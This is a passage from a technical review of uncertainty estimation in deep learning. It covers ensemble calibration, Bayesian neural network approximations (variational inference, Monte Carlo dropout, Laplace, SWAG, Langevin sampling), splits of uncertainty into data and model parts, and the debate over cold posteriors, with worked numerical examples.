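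Averaging improved the calibration of ordinary networks because they are overconfident. When each network had already been corrected by temperature scaling, averaging raised the ECE from 2.1% to 13.2%, although log loss still improved, as Jensen's inequality guarantees. *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?* (2021) also concludes that averaging calibrated members worsens calibration, and *Towards Reliable Uncertainty Quantification via Deep Ensembles in Multi-output Regression Task* (2023) found that regression ensembles also tend to be underconfident.

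Rahaman and Thiery recommend averaging first, then fitting one temperature to the averaged prediction. In their experiments the best temperature was always below 1, which makes the prediction more confident. Fitting the temperature takes almost no compute and is worth doing whenever labelled validation data are available.

The effect of temperature scaling on ensembles under shift is less certain. Rahaman and Thiery tested it on noisy CIFAR-10 images, using networks trained on only 1,000 examples with mixup, which blends pairs of training images and tends to make networks underconfident. The ECE was 6.6% for single networks, 15.1% for the plain ensemble and 1.7% for the ensemble after temperature scaling. But ordinary networks become overconfident as images get worse, and a slightly underconfident ensemble has some margin against this. Fitting a temperature on clean data removes that margin,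 so anyone who expects a large shift should check the ensemble on shifted examples with and without temperature scaling.

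## What is a Bayesian neural network, and how do the courses approximate one?

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights, whereas an ordinary network has one fixed value for each weight. Its prediction is an average over many settings of the weights, in which more plausible settings count for more. Settings that fit the training data equally well may disagree about an unfamiliar input, so the average should be less confident there. Nobody can compute this average exactly for a network of useful size, so the Bayesian courses spend much of their time on approximations, each of which leaves out part of the uncertainty.

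### Prior, likelihood and posterior

The prior, p(w), is a probability distribution over the weights w before seeing any data. The likelihood, p(D|w), is the probability of the training data D if the weights are w. Bayes' rule combines them into the posterior, the distribution over the weights after seeing the data:

$$p(w \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid w)\,p(w)}{p(D)}$$

Wilson's biased coin has only one unknown, the chance λ of tails, so the whole calculation is short. A uniform prior gives every λ between 0 and 1 a density of 1. After one flip that lands tails, the likelihood is λ, and dividing by the total, 1/2, gives a posterior density of 2λ. Averaging over it produces the 2/3 from his tutorial, where maximum likelihood predicted tails with certainty:

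$$\int_0^1 \lambda \times 2\lambda \, d\lambda = \frac{2}{3}.$$

One tail makes λ = 0.3 less plausible but doesn't rule it out, and the average takes account of that.

For a network, the prior on each weight is usually a bell curve centred on zero, which favours small weights. In classification, the likelihood is the product of the probabilities the network gives to the correct training labels. Taking negative logarithms turns the likelihood into the usual log loss and the prior into weight decay, a common penalty on large weights. Ordinary training with weight decay therefore moves the weights towards the peak of the posterior. Hauberg tells students that this does not estimate model uncertainty, since it still gives a single setting of the weights.

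The term p(D) is hard to compute because it is an integral over all the weights at once. Trying every combination of only ten values for each of 100 weights would take 10¹⁰⁰ evaluations, and image networks have millions of weights.

The Bayesian model average has the same problem, but sampling can estimate it:

$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\,p(w \mid D)\,dw \approx \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J} p(y \mid x, w_j)$$

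Each $w_j$ is a complete setting of the weights, drawn at random from the posterior. For the coin, five draws might be 0.32, 0.55, 0.71, 0.84 and 0.95. Their average, 0.67, is already close to 2/3. For a network, each draw requires a full forward pass, and the draws have to come from an approximate posterior.

### A case with an exact answer

Gal starts with a model simple enough to solve exactly. It predicts a quantity as a weighted sum of fixed features. Because the noise and the prior over the weights are both bell curves, the posterior is too.

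With one feature, the model is y = wx plus noise. Suppose the noise and the prior on w both have variance 1. A single measurement at x = 1 halves the variance of w to 0.5, and the variance of a new prediction at x is

$$1 + 0.5x^2.$$

The 1 is data uncertainty and the other term is model uncertainty. The total is 1.5 at x = 1, where the measurement was taken, and 51 at x = 10. In *Bayesian Neural Networks*, a tutorial that shares much of its material with Wilson's, Maddox explains that model uncertainty grows with x because x multiplies the uncertainty about the weight. A hundred measurements at x = 1 would cut model uncertainty at x = 10 from 50 to about 1, but data uncertainty would stay at 1.

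The courses want this behaviour from a neural network, and the model has it without training on unfamiliar inputs. But the calculation doesn't carry over to neural networks. With K features, it requires inverting a K-by-K matrix, which is slow when K is large. In a classifier, multiplying the softmax likelihood by a bell-curve prior doesn't give another bell curve, so there is no formula for the posterior.

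### Variational inference

Variational inference replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution q and adjusts q to match it as closely as possible. The usual q gives each weight its own normal distribution, with mean m and standard deviation σ, and treats the weights as independent.

"Close" needs a definition. Gal gives students a posterior with mean 0 and variance 1 and asks which of two bell curves approximates it better, one with mean 10 and variance 1 or one with mean 0 and variance 10. Choosing whichever predicts best would fail, because that always favours a q with no width at all. The courses use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

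$$\text{KL}(q, p) = \int q(w) \ln \frac{q(w)}{p(w)}\,dw,$$

which is zero if the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. It is 50 for the curve in the wrong place and 3.3 for the curve that is too wide, so it favours the wide one. Gal warns that a different measure could reverse such a choice, whereas exact Bayesian inference has only one right answer.

The divergence from the posterior can't be computed directly, because it contains the unknown p(D). But for any q,

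$$\ln p(D) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_q[\ln p(D \mid w)] - \text{KL}(q, \text{prior})}_{\text{ELBO}} + \text{KL}(q, \text{posterior}).$$

The left side doesn't depend on q, so raising the ELBO (evidence lower bound) lowers q's divergence from the posterior by the same amount. The ELBO contains only quantities that one can compute or estimate.

The two terms of the ELBO pull in opposite directions. The first rewards fitting the data and on its own would put all of q on the best-fitting weights. The second penalises distance from the prior and on its own would make q equal to the prior. For one weight and a prior with variance 1, the penalty is

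$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\sigma^2 + m^2 - 1 - \ln \sigma^2\right).$$

With m = 0.5, it is 0.44 for σ = 0.5 and 1.93 for σ = 0.1. Making σ five times smaller increases it by about 1.5, which is worthwhile only if the expected log likelihood rises by more than that.

Training also needs the slope of the ELBO with respect to m and σ. Gal illustrates the difficulty with the average of w + w², where w has mean μ and standard deviation σ. The exact average is μ + μ² + σ², so its slope with respect to μ is 1 + 2μ. But if a program draws a number for w and then differentiates w + w² with respect to μ, it gets zero, because μ no longer appears in the expression.

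The reparametrisation trick is to write the draw as w = μ + σε, where ε is random noise with mean 0 and variance 1. The draw is now an explicit function of μ, so we can calculate the slope with respect to μ, which is 1 + 2μ + 2σε. With μ = 1 and σ = 0.5, a draw of ε = 0.4 gives a slope of 3.4 and ε = −0.4 gives 2.6. Over many draws, the slopes average to the correct value of 3.

A training step therefore goes as follows:

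1. Draw a fresh ε for every weight and compute w = m + σε.
2. Run a batch of training examples through the network with those weights.
3. Compute the loss and add the penalty for distance from the prior.
4. Update every m and σ by gradient descent.

To predict, one draws several sets of weights from the trained distribution q and averages the outputs. This method is called Bayes by Backprop, and Gavves teaches it in Amsterdam. It stores two numbers per weight, so a network that already fills a graphics processor would have to shrink by half, as Gal points out.

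The independence assumption can make variational inference underestimate the uncertainty that matters under distribution shift. Suppose a model computes a score for "cow" by adding a weight for the animal and a weight for grass, and every training photograph of a cow has both. The data then determine only the sum of the two weights. If each weight has a prior variance of 1 and the data measure the sum with an error of 0.1, each weight has a standard deviation of 0.71 under the exact posterior but 0.10 under the best independent q. For a cow on a beach, only the animal's weight counts, so variational inference would understate the model uncertainty by a factor of seven.

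A q of this kind also covers only one region of the posterior. Places where q is zero add nothing to the KL divergence, so missing part of the posterior increases it only slightly. If the posterior has two separate, equally probable regions and q matches one of them exactly, the divergence is only ln 2, or about 0.69.

### Monte Carlo dropout

Gal's own method avoids the extra parameters. The short program in his first lecture uses a network with two hidden layers of 512 units. It sets `training=True` to keep dropout on, so each unit has a 0.5 chance of being off on any pass. The program averages 100 passes and plots a band of two standard deviations on either side of the mean.

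The argument that this approximates a posterior comes in the second lecture. Switching off a unit has the same effect as setting all the weights that lead out of it to zero. If a unit's outgoing weights are 0.4 and −0.2, half of the passes use those values and the other half use 0 and 0. Each pass with dropout is therefore a pass with a random set of weights. Gal takes the distribution of these random weights as the q of variational inference and works out the ELBO for regression. After rescaling, maximising it means minimising

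$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}(y_n - \hat{y}_n)^2 + \lambda_1 \lVert M_1 \rVert^2 + \lambda_2 \lVert M_2 \rVert^2, \qquad \lambda_i = \frac{\sigma^2(1-p_i)}{s^2 N},$$

where $\hat{y}_n$ is the output of one random pass, $M_1$ and $M_2$ are the weights of the two layers, $p_i$ is the dropout rate, σ² the noise variance and s² the prior variance. This is the ordinary objective for training with dropout and weight decay. Gal concludes that anyone who has trained a network this way has already trained a Bayesian neural network.

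The opening program doesn't quite follow the theory. It has no weight decay, and its band shows only the spread among the passes, leaving out measurement noise. The program in the second lecture adds the correct weight decay and includes the noise variance σ² in the predictive variance.

The method requires no extra memory or training for a network that already uses dropout, but 100 passes take 100 times as much computation per prediction. Users also tend to choose the dropout rate arbitrarily. In the theory, the rate is part of q, so Gal tells students to tune it using the ELBO or log likelihood on validation data.

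The theory itself has drawn two objections. Maddox notes, citing Hron and colleagues, that the KL divergence is undefined. Dropout gives a weight a substantial probability of being exactly zero, but a bell-curve prior gives any single value a probability of zero, so the ratio inside the logarithm has no finite value. Gal's slide has an approximate equals sign at this step. Wilson objects that the spread doesn't vanish with more data, as it would in a true Bayesian model average. With a fixed dropout rate of 0.5, half of the units are off in each pass whether the network has seen a thousand examples or a billion. Tuning the rate could reduce this problem, but many users never tune it. The argument is better read as motivation for a method that takes little computation than as proof that the method's uncertainty is Bayesian.

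### The Laplace approximation

The Laplace approximation starts from a network that someone has already trained. It fits a bell curve around the trained weights, using the curvature of the loss:

1. Train as usual, with weight decay, to reach weights $\hat{w}$ near a peak of the posterior.
2. Compute the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss at $\hat{w}$. Here the loss is the negative log posterior.
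3. Use a bell curve with mean $\hat{w}$ and the inverse of the Hessian as its covariance.
4. Draw weights from this curve and average the predictions.

A weight's variance is small if the loss rises steeply as the weight changes, because the data then determine the weight well, and large if the loss is nearly flat.

The coin example shows how rough the Laplace approximation can be. After three tails and one head with a uniform prior, the posterior is proportional to λ³(1 − λ) and peaks at 0.75. The second derivative of its negative logarithm there is 21.3, so the approximation has a variance of 1/21.3 and a standard deviation of 0.22. The exact posterior has a mean of 0.67 and a standard deviation of 0.18. The approximation puts 12% of its probability on values of λ above 1, which are impossible.

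For large networks, the main difficulty is the size of the Hessian, which has as many entries as the square of the number of weights. Wilson teaches two shortcuts. One keeps only the diagonal, which treats the weights as independent again. The other, K-FAC, approximates each layer's part of the Hessian as a product of two small matrices. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, these matrices have 2 million entries in total instead of a trillion. A third shortcut, which Hauberg describes as hit-or-miss, applies the method only to the last layer.

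The Hessian of a neural network may imply negative variances, which a covariance matrix can't contain. The usual remedy is the generalised Gauss–Newton matrix, which keeps the part of the Hessian that can never be negative and drops a part that is often small. Using this matrix amounts to treating the network as a linear function of its weights near $\hat{w}$. In his second lecture, Hauberg therefore teaches linearised Laplace, which uses the same linear function to make predictions.

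A network with two weights shows why this helps. Let its output be $w_1 w_2 x$, with both weights equal to 1 after training. The weights 2 and 0.5 give the same function. Near the trained values, raising one weight and lowering the other by the same amount barely changes the output. The Laplace approximation therefore gives this direction a large variance and could easily draw the weights 2 and 0. With those weights, the real network outputs 0 for every input, which contradicts the training data, while the linear version, $(w_1 + w_2 - 1)x$, still outputs $x$. Hauberg blames such redundant directions for the plain method's failure and argues that they become more common as networks grow.

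Neither version covers more than one peak of the posterior, as Maddox points out.

### SWAG

SWAG (stochastic weight averaging-Gaussian) also fits one bell curve, but bases its shape on the path the weights take during training. Ordinary training updates the weights on random batches of data, so with a constant learning rate they keep moving around a low region of the loss. Wilson cites theory that these movements approximate random draws from a bell curve.

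According to Maddox, SWAG starts saving the weights at intervals after about 75% of training, then computes their average and covariance. Suppose one weight has the values 0.9, 1.1, 1.0, 1.2 and 0.8 in five snapshots, while another has 2.1, 1.9, 2.0, 1.8 and 2.2. Their means are 1 and 2, each has a variance of 0.025, and they move in exactly opposite directions, so their correlation is −1. SWAG's covariance is half the full covariance of the snapshots plus half a version that keeps only the variances. Each variance therefore stays at 0.025, while the correlation shrinks to −0.5. At test time, SWAG draws several sets of weights from a Gaussian with this average and covariance and averages their predictions.

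SWAG adds little computation to training because its snapshots come from a run that had to happen anyway. The width of the curve is harder to justify, because a higher learning rate makes the weights move further and widens the curve, although the true posterior doesn't depend on the learning rate. Maddox acknowledges that the theory's assumptions don't quite hold for deep networks. SWAG also covers only the region where training ended.

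Wilson and Maddox teach a related method, subspace inference, based on the observation that training moves the weights mostly within a few directions. It chooses a centre $\hat{w}$ and a few directions P, then restricts the weights to

$$w = \hat{w} + Pz,$$

where z is a short list of numbers. They used five numbers for an image network with 36 million weights. A posterior over five numbers is small enough for accurate sampling methods, but all uncertainty outside the chosen directions is lost.

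### Langevin sampling

Langevin sampling doesn't fit a bell curve. It moves through the space of weights at random, in such a way that it spends more time where the posterior is high:

$$w_{k+1} = w_k - \alpha\,\nabla U(w_k) + \sqrt{2\alpha}\;\varepsilon_k$$

Here α is the step size, $\varepsilon_k$ is fresh random noise and U is the negative log posterior. (Wilson's slide calls U the log posterior, but the minus sign in the formula means it has to be the negative log posterior.) Without the noise, this is ordinary gradient descent, which would stop at a peak of the posterior. The noise keeps the weights moving, and the weights along the path serve as the samples.

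For one weight whose posterior is a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, the slope of U is w. With α = 0.01, each step multiplies w by 0.99 and adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.14. After many steps, the samples have a variance of 1.005, almost exactly right. With α = 0.5, the variance is 1.33, a third too large. Smaller steps are therefore more accurate, but they make successive samples nearly the same, so exploring the posterior takes longer.

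The stochastic version estimates the slope from a batch of examples, so each step takes about as much computation as a step of ordinary training. In principle, a long enough run with shrinking steps visits every region in proportion to its posterior probability, but in practice a run may never leave the first valley of the loss that it enters. Wilson recommends a learning rate that rises and falls in cycles, with large steps to move between valleys and small ones to sample within them.

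The methods differ most in storage. For a network with 10 million weights, they need roughly the following:

| Method | Numbers to store | Work beyond ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| Variational inference | 20 million | New random weights at every step |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 10 million | None if the network already uses dropout |
| Laplace, full matrix | 50 trillion | Second derivatives after training |
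| Laplace, diagonal only | 20 million | Second derivatives after training |
| SWAG with 20 snapshots | 220 million | Saving snapshots late in training |
| Langevin with 30 samples | 300 million | A long run to get distinct samples |

### Why infinitely wide networks are Gaussian processes

Weights matter only through the function they produce, and Wilson argues that Bayesian inference would ideally work on functions directly. A Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over functions, makes this possible. Under a Gaussian process, the function's values at any finite set of inputs have a joint Gaussian distribution.

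Radford Neal found the connection with neural networks in the 1990s. Take a network with one hidden layer of J units:

$$f(x) = b + \sum_{i=1}^{J} v_i\,h(x; u_i)$$

Draw all the weights at random from the prior, independently for each unit, and give each output weight $v_i$ a mean of zero and a variance of $\sigma_v^2/J$. At a given input, f(x) is then a sum of J small, independent random terms. By the central limit theorem, such a sum approaches a bell curve as J grows. Dividing the variance by J keeps the total from growing with the number of units. The same argument applies to the values at several inputs together, so with a bell-curve prior on b as well, the infinitely wide network is a Gaussian process. The covariance between its values at two inputs is

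$$\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_v^2\,\mathbb{E}_u[h(x;u)\,h(x';u)],$$

where $\sigma_b^2$ is the variance of b. Inputs that produce similar responses in the hidden units therefore have similar outputs.

For regression with Gaussian noise, a Gaussian process has an exact posterior, so it needs none of the approximations above. But an infinitely wide network of this kind has a fixed measure of similarity between inputs, whereas an ordinary network learns from the data which inputs to treat as similar. Wilson quotes David MacKay, who asked in 1998 whether replacing networks with Gaussian processes had thrown the baby out with the bathwater. One answer Wilson teaches is deep kernel learning, in which a network learns the features and a Gaussian process makes predictions from them.

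### Splitting the uncertainty by entropy

With several sampled models, one can try to separate data uncertainty from model uncertainty. In the University of Oxford course, this comes in the twelfth topic, after students have learned to draw the samples. The formula for a classifier is the difference of entropies from the opening section:

$$\underbrace{H\left[\frac{1}{J}\sum_j p_j\right]}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{J}\sum_j H[p_j]}_{\text{data part}} + \text{model part}$$

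Here $p_j$ is the list of class probabilities from sampled model j. The model part is the mutual information between the label and the weights, which is how much we expect learning the correct weights to reduce uncertainty about the label. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) points out that this mutual information makes sense only if the weights are random, so a single trained network has no model part.

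The table shows three pairs of sampled models that choose between two classes. Entropies are in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms.

| Probabilities of the first class | Total | Data part | Model part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 0.9 and 0.9 | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0 |

The first two pairs have the same total entropy, as did the two photographs in the opening section. Only the split distinguishes them, and more than half of the first pair's uncertainty is in the model part.

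Gal explains that if the same image appears in the training data with both labels, every sampled model should predict 0.5, because that gives the lowest loss. Far from the training data, nothing forces the models to agree, so half may predict one class and half the other. He uses model uncertainty in active learning to choose which images an expert should label. In one example, he trains a digit classifier on at most 1,000 labelled images instead of the usual 60,000. Choosing the images with the highest total entropy could waste the expert's time on blurred digits that nobody can read.

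### The dispute over the split

*Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* calls the entropy split standard for active learning, deciding when to withhold a prediction, and detecting OOD inputs. But Bickford Smith and colleagues regard its parts as only estimates, which can be poor when data are scarce.

Suppose Wilson's coin is fair and the first flip lands tails. The predicted probability of tails on the next flip is then 2/3, which gives an entropy of 0.64. Averaging the entropy over the posterior gives a data part of exactly 0.50, so the model part is 0.14. More flips will raise the uncertainty to 0.69, the entropy of a fair coin, although the split suggests they will lower it to 0.50. The arithmetic is correct, but the posterior after one flip predicts future flips poorly.

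Bickford Smith and colleagues ran a similar experiment, simulating 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 flips of a fair coin, repeated 50 times. The error shrank as the number of flips grew. The conditions were as favourable as possible, because the Bayesian inference was exact and the true answer was among the model's candidates. A neural network has neither advantage, so there is little reason to expect its split to be more accurate.

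They also reject the common claim that, on inputs unlike the training data, model uncertainty rises while data uncertainty stays the same. Both estimates come from the network's own outputs, and neither is guaranteed to be right on such inputs.

The model part was still useful in their active-learning experiments, where choosing examples by it worked better than choosing by total entropy, even though total entropy better estimated how much uncertainty unlimited data would remove. Their explanation is that active learning collects a few labels at a time, and the model part is better at estimating what the next label will reveal about the weights. It therefore seems reasonable to use the model part to rank examples for labelling, but not to estimate how much a hospital's uncertainty would fall if it collected more data.

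Other critics question whether mutual information is the right quantity. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) cites an earlier finding that it isn't highest under complete ignorance. Before any flips, when every λ is equally plausible, the coin's total entropy is 0.69, but the model part is only 0.19. The model part would be 0.69 if the only possibilities were a coin that always lands heads and one that always lands tails.

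The paper prefers to split the variance for each class:

$$\bar{p}(1-\bar{p}) = \frac{1}{J}\sum_j p_j(1-p_j) + \frac{1}{J}\sum_j (p_j - \bar{p})^2,$$

where $\bar{p}$ is the average probability. For the models that give 0.9 and 0.1, the total is 0.25, the data part 0.09 and the model part 0.16. The paper says this version avoids the problems with mutual information. But if complete ignorance means that every λ is equally plausible, the model part is 0.08 for the ignorant case and 0.25 for the two extreme coins, so the change doesn't seem to solve this one.

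*Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues, 2026) shows that some combinations of data and model uncertainty are impossible with only a few sampled models. Suppose there are two models and two classes, and one model is certain of the first class while the other gives it a probability of 0.9. The total uncertainty is 0.20, of which 0.16 is data uncertainty and 0.04 is model uncertainty. No other pair of predictions with the same total has less data uncertainty, so when two models are confident in the same class, the formula always attributes most of the uncertainty to noise.

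This restriction applies only when the data part is below ln 2 divided by the number of models, which is 0.35 for two models and 0.07 for ten. Larger networks are more confident, so the restriction affects more of their predictions. When Christensen and colleagues increased their image networks from 4 million to 41 million parameters, the model part fell to about 20% of the total. They say the restriction explains only some of this drop. A small model part from a few large networks is therefore weak evidence that the networks have learned enough.

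The labels "data uncertainty" and "model uncertainty" depend on what one averages over. *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) describes a 2024 method for language models that generates several clarifications of an ambiguous question and compares the answers. If someone asks who won the World Cup without giving a year, each clarified question has a definite answer, but the answers differ, so the mutual information is high, as it would be for sampled models that disagree. The method uses the same formula as the Oxford course but swaps the labels. The mutual information is treated as data uncertainty, because the ambiguity is in the question, and the average entropy as model uncertainty.

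Bickford Smith and colleagues instead propose starting from a decision and the losses it could lead to. They define uncertainty as the expected loss of the best available action, and the reducible part as the expected fall in that loss after collecting data in a specified way. Their measure of uncertainty is the variance under squared error and the entropy under log loss. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) calls this the closest work to its own approach.

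In the eye-screening example from the NeurIPS tutorial, missing a disease has a loss of 10 and a false alarm has a loss of 1. The best verdict is "healthy" for a patient with a 5% chance of disease and "diseased" for a patient with a 50% chance, and the expected loss is 0.5 in both cases. The second patient's diagnosis is far more uncertain when measured by entropy (0.69 against 0.20), but a test that settled the diagnosis would reduce the expected loss by the same amount for both.

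## Do the Bayesian approximations work, and is an ensemble one of them?

Bayesian approximations have a mixed record in neural networks, and a deep ensemble approximates a Bayesian average only under certain conditions. The two 2020 tutorials disagree on both points. Tran and colleagues teach that Bayesian methods and ensembles are different ways of thinking, while Wilson teaches that ensembles are among the best Bayesian approximations available. The dispute matters in practice because, if ensembles succeed by approximating the exact Bayesian average, a closer approximation should do even better. Later experiments support this on data like the training data, but under covariate shift the exact average can be worse than an ordinary network.

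### What separates an ensemble from a Bayesian average

Tran and colleagues point to two differences between Bayesian models and ensembles. A Bayesian model starts from a prior over infinitely many functions and weights each one by its posterior probability. An ensemble gives equal weight to a handful of networks and can combine them by any rule, even one with no probabilistic meaning, such as a majority vote. They accept that people often present one as a special case of the other, but say this works only in trivial settings.

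*The Case for Bayesian Deep Learning* (Wilson, 2020) argues that averaging is what makes a method Bayesian. It describes ordinary training as a very crude Bayesian approximation that puts all of the posterior probability on one setting of the weights. An ensemble of five networks spreads that probability over five settings that all fit the data well. Because the aim is to estimate the average prediction, the five need not be random draws from the posterior, but they should fit well and predict differently. A second copy of the same function adds almost nothing to the average. Like Fort and colleagues, Wilson thinks the methods labelled Bayesian in the 2019 benchmark did worse than ensembles because each covered only one valley of the loss.

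Suppose the loss has two valleys, each holding half of the posterior probability. For some image, networks in one valley give "cat" a probability of 0.95, and networks in the other give it 0.20. The exact average over the posterior is 0.575. An ensemble with one network from each valley also gives 0.575, while a method confined to the first valley gives 0.95 however many samples it draws.

But if the first valley has 90% of the probability, the exact average is 0.875. The ensemble still predicts 0.575, so the single-valley method is closer. The share of ensemble members that end up in a valley depends on the starting weights and the training procedure, and it need not match the valley's posterior probability.

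The coin example from Wilson's tutorial shows a more basic difference between an ensemble and a Bayesian average. After one tail, the likelihood has a single peak, so ten models fitted from different starting values all give tails a probability of 1, while the Bayesian average gives it 2/3. An ensemble therefore resembles a Bayesian average only if training finds several different solutions. Neural networks usually have many, which makes Wilson's claim plausible for them, but it has to be tested by experiment.

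Wilson and Izmailov (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, compared an ensemble and variational inference with a nearly exact solution to a small regression problem. They obtained that solution from 200 runs of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), a sampling method that uses the slope of the log posterior to make long moves through the space of weights, then rejects some moves to correct its errors. An ensemble of 50 networks came close to the HMC result, and got closer as they added members. Variational inference was far too confident in the gaps between clusters of data, and drawing more samples didn't help. This supports Wilson's view that ensembles approximate Bayesian inference, though the problem was tiny and the only other method tested was a version of variational inference that treats the weights as independent.

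Both tutorials cite Thomas Minka's argument that Bayesian averaging is not the same as combining models. Suppose that before each flip someone picks at random between two coins, one that lands tails 80% of the time and one that lands tails 20% of the time. The true chance of tails is 0.5. A Bayesian who assumes that a single coin made all the flips also starts at 0.5. But each tail multiplies the odds in favour of the first coin by four, and each head divides them by four. After 1,000 flips the numbers of tails and heads typically differ by 25 or so, which makes the Bayesian almost certain of one coin. The Bayesian then predicts a chance of about 0.8 or 0.2, so more data has made the prediction worse. An equal mixture of the two coins would still correctly predict 0.5.

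Some ensembles keep such a mixture permanently, which is a good reason to regard ensembles in general as different from Bayesian approximations. Wilson answers that deep ensembles don't keep it. Their members fit the same kind of network to the same data, so they should converge as the amount of data grows, just as the posterior does. Tran and colleagues therefore seem right about ensembles in general, and Wilson seems roughly right about deep ensembles. Wilson also concedes that single-valley methods may be the better choice for a fixed amount of computation.

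### MultiSWAG

Wilson's extension, MultiSWAG, combines variety between loss valleys with variety inside each one. It trains several networks from different starting weights, fits a SWAG bell curve around each, draws 20 networks from every curve, and averages all their predictions. Training takes as long as for an ordinary ensemble, but prediction takes longer because, with ten training runs, MultiSWAG runs 200 networks on each input instead of ten.

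Wilson and Izmailov tested MultiSWAG on the corrupted CIFAR-10 images from Ovadia and colleagues' benchmark. On heavily blurred images, it had a clearly lower log loss than a deep ensemble, even with many training runs. On lightly blurred images, it helped mainly when there were few runs. The trends were similar for the other corruptions.

Part of this gain probably has little to do with Bayesian averaging. Wilson and Izmailov also beat the deep ensemble with MultiSWA, which keeps only the centre of each bell curve and so needs no more computation at prediction time than the ensemble does. The centre is the average of the weights late in training, and such averages tend to lie in flat regions of the loss, where networks generalise better. Anyone who wants to improve an existing ensemble with little extra computation could try MultiSWA first.

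The NeurIPS slides include their own hybrid, which puts probability distributions with several peaks on BatchEnsemble's short lists of multipliers. Tran and colleagues recommend it because it combines local and global exploration. The two sides therefore disagree more about what to call these methods than about what to build.

### Why colder posteriors predicted better

Wilson's case assumes that the exact Bayesian average is a good target. Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, cast doubt on that. One of the team was Snoek, of the NeurIPS tutorial. They altered the posterior with a temperature T:

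$$p_T(w \mid D) \propto \bigl[p(D \mid w)\,p(w)\bigr]^{1/T}$$

At T = 1 this is Bayes' rule. A "cold" posterior has T below 1, which treats the data as if every training example had occurred 1/T times and also narrows the prior. As T falls towards zero, all the probability moves to the weights at the highest peak, which is what ordinary training looks for. (This is not the temperature of temperature scaling.)

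For Wilson's coin, after one tail and with a uniform prior, the predicted chance of another tail is

$$\frac{1/T + 1}{1/T + 2},$$

which is 0.67 at T = 1, 0.92 at T = 0.1 and 0.99 at T = 0.01. The colder the posterior, the more it trusts a single flip.

Wenzel and colleagues used a form of Langevin sampling with momentum to sample the posteriors of a 20-layer image classifier for CIFAR-10 and a text network that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. For CIFAR-10, they ran the sampler for 1,500 passes through the data and averaged 27 networks. At temperature T = 1, the average predicted worse than a single network with ordinary training. Cooling the posterior below T = 0.1 improved both accuracy and log loss, and even at T = 0.0001 the average beat the single network. On the film reviews, the best temperatures were between about 0.01 and 0.2. Cooling also improved the Brier score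 and the expected calibration error (ECE).

If the prior and the likelihood are right, T = 1 should be best on average. The result therefore means that the sampling was inaccurate, or that the prior or the likelihood was wrong.

Wenzel and colleagues found little wrong with the sampling. On small networks with artificial data, where T = 1 is best by construction, their sampler agreed with HMC. Cold posteriors still performed better when they changed the batch size between 32 and 256. They also estimated how well T = 1 would do with infinitely many samples, and it was still worse than cold posteriors.

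The prior looked more suspicious. They drew random networks from the standard prior, a normal distribution with variance 1 for each weight, and each network assigned most CIFAR-10 images to just a few classes. Nobody would expect that of photographs before seeing any. None of the other variances they tried removed the effect, and it grew stronger in larger networks.

Cooling was already common, though few had mentioned it. Wenzel and colleagues list four earlier sampling papers that used cold posteriors, at least two of them by accident. Several papers on variational inference had multiplied the penalty for distance from the prior by a factor between 1/2 and 0.00001, which has a similar effect. Wenzel and colleagues knew of no published work in which Bayesian deep learning performed well at T = 1. Tran and colleagues complain that so many methods adjust Bayes' rule in ways like these that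 it becomes unclear what the model is.

### Wilson's reply

Wilson and Izmailov say it would be surprising if a temperature of T = 1 were best, because every model of real data is wrong in some way, and statisticians have long adjusted the temperature to allow for that. They think someone who knows a model is wrong and fits T to the data reports their beliefs more honestly than someone who insists on T = 1.

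They also defend the prior. A single random network favours a few classes because its weights are too large, which pushes the softmax towards 0 or 1. Different random networks favour different classes, so their average is close to even. Smaller weights remove the preference, and a modest amount of training data soon overrides it. They argue that it matters more whether the prior treats similar images similarly. They found that random networks give more strongly correlated outputs for two handwritten digits of the same class than for digits of different classes.

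Another of their arguments concerns the small number of samples. Suppose a network has 10 million weights, each with an independent posterior of mean 0 and variance 1. The average of ten draws should be near zero in every weight, but its distance from zero across all weights is about √(10⁷/10) = 1,000. Draws from a colder posterior would stay closer to the true mean. However, this example averages weights, while a Bayesian average is over predictions. Wenzel and colleagues' estimate for infinitely many samples also counts against the argument.

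Finally, Wilson and Izmailov argue that a cold posterior is the ordinary posterior of a model with a different likelihood. Wenzel and colleagues call this argument wrong, though it does hold for regression with Gaussian noise, where raising the likelihood to a power only changes the noise variance. It is harder to apply to a classifier, because probabilities raised to a power no longer add up to 1. At T = 0.5 we square them, so a network's 0.9 and 0.1 become 0.81 and 0.01, which add up to 0.82, while 0.5 and 0.5 become 0.25 and 0.25, which add up to 0.5. Turning these back into probabilities means dividing by a total that depends on the weights, and this changes the posterior.

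Misspecification is the best of these arguments. It explains why the optimal temperature might not be exactly 1, but gives no reason to expect it to be a hundred times lower. The argument also creates a problem for Wilson, because if T = 1 is not the right target, being close to the exact Bayesian average is no longer a merit in itself and can't explain why ensembles do well.

### Long runs of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

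A year later, *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021) ran HMC for a long time on the two types of network that Wenzel and colleagues used. HMC is far too slow for everyday use in deep learning, but it gives a nearly exact answer. At T = 1, the Bayesian average predicted better than both ordinary training and a deep ensemble of 50 networks.

The paper attributes most of the cold posterior effect to data augmentation. Wenzel and colleagues had trained their image network on randomly flipped and shifted copies of each photograph. Ten altered copies of one cat photograph provide more information than a single observation but less than ten independent ones, and the usual likelihood cannot represent this. When the researchers reran Wenzel and colleagues' code without augmentation, cold posteriors no longer had an advantage.

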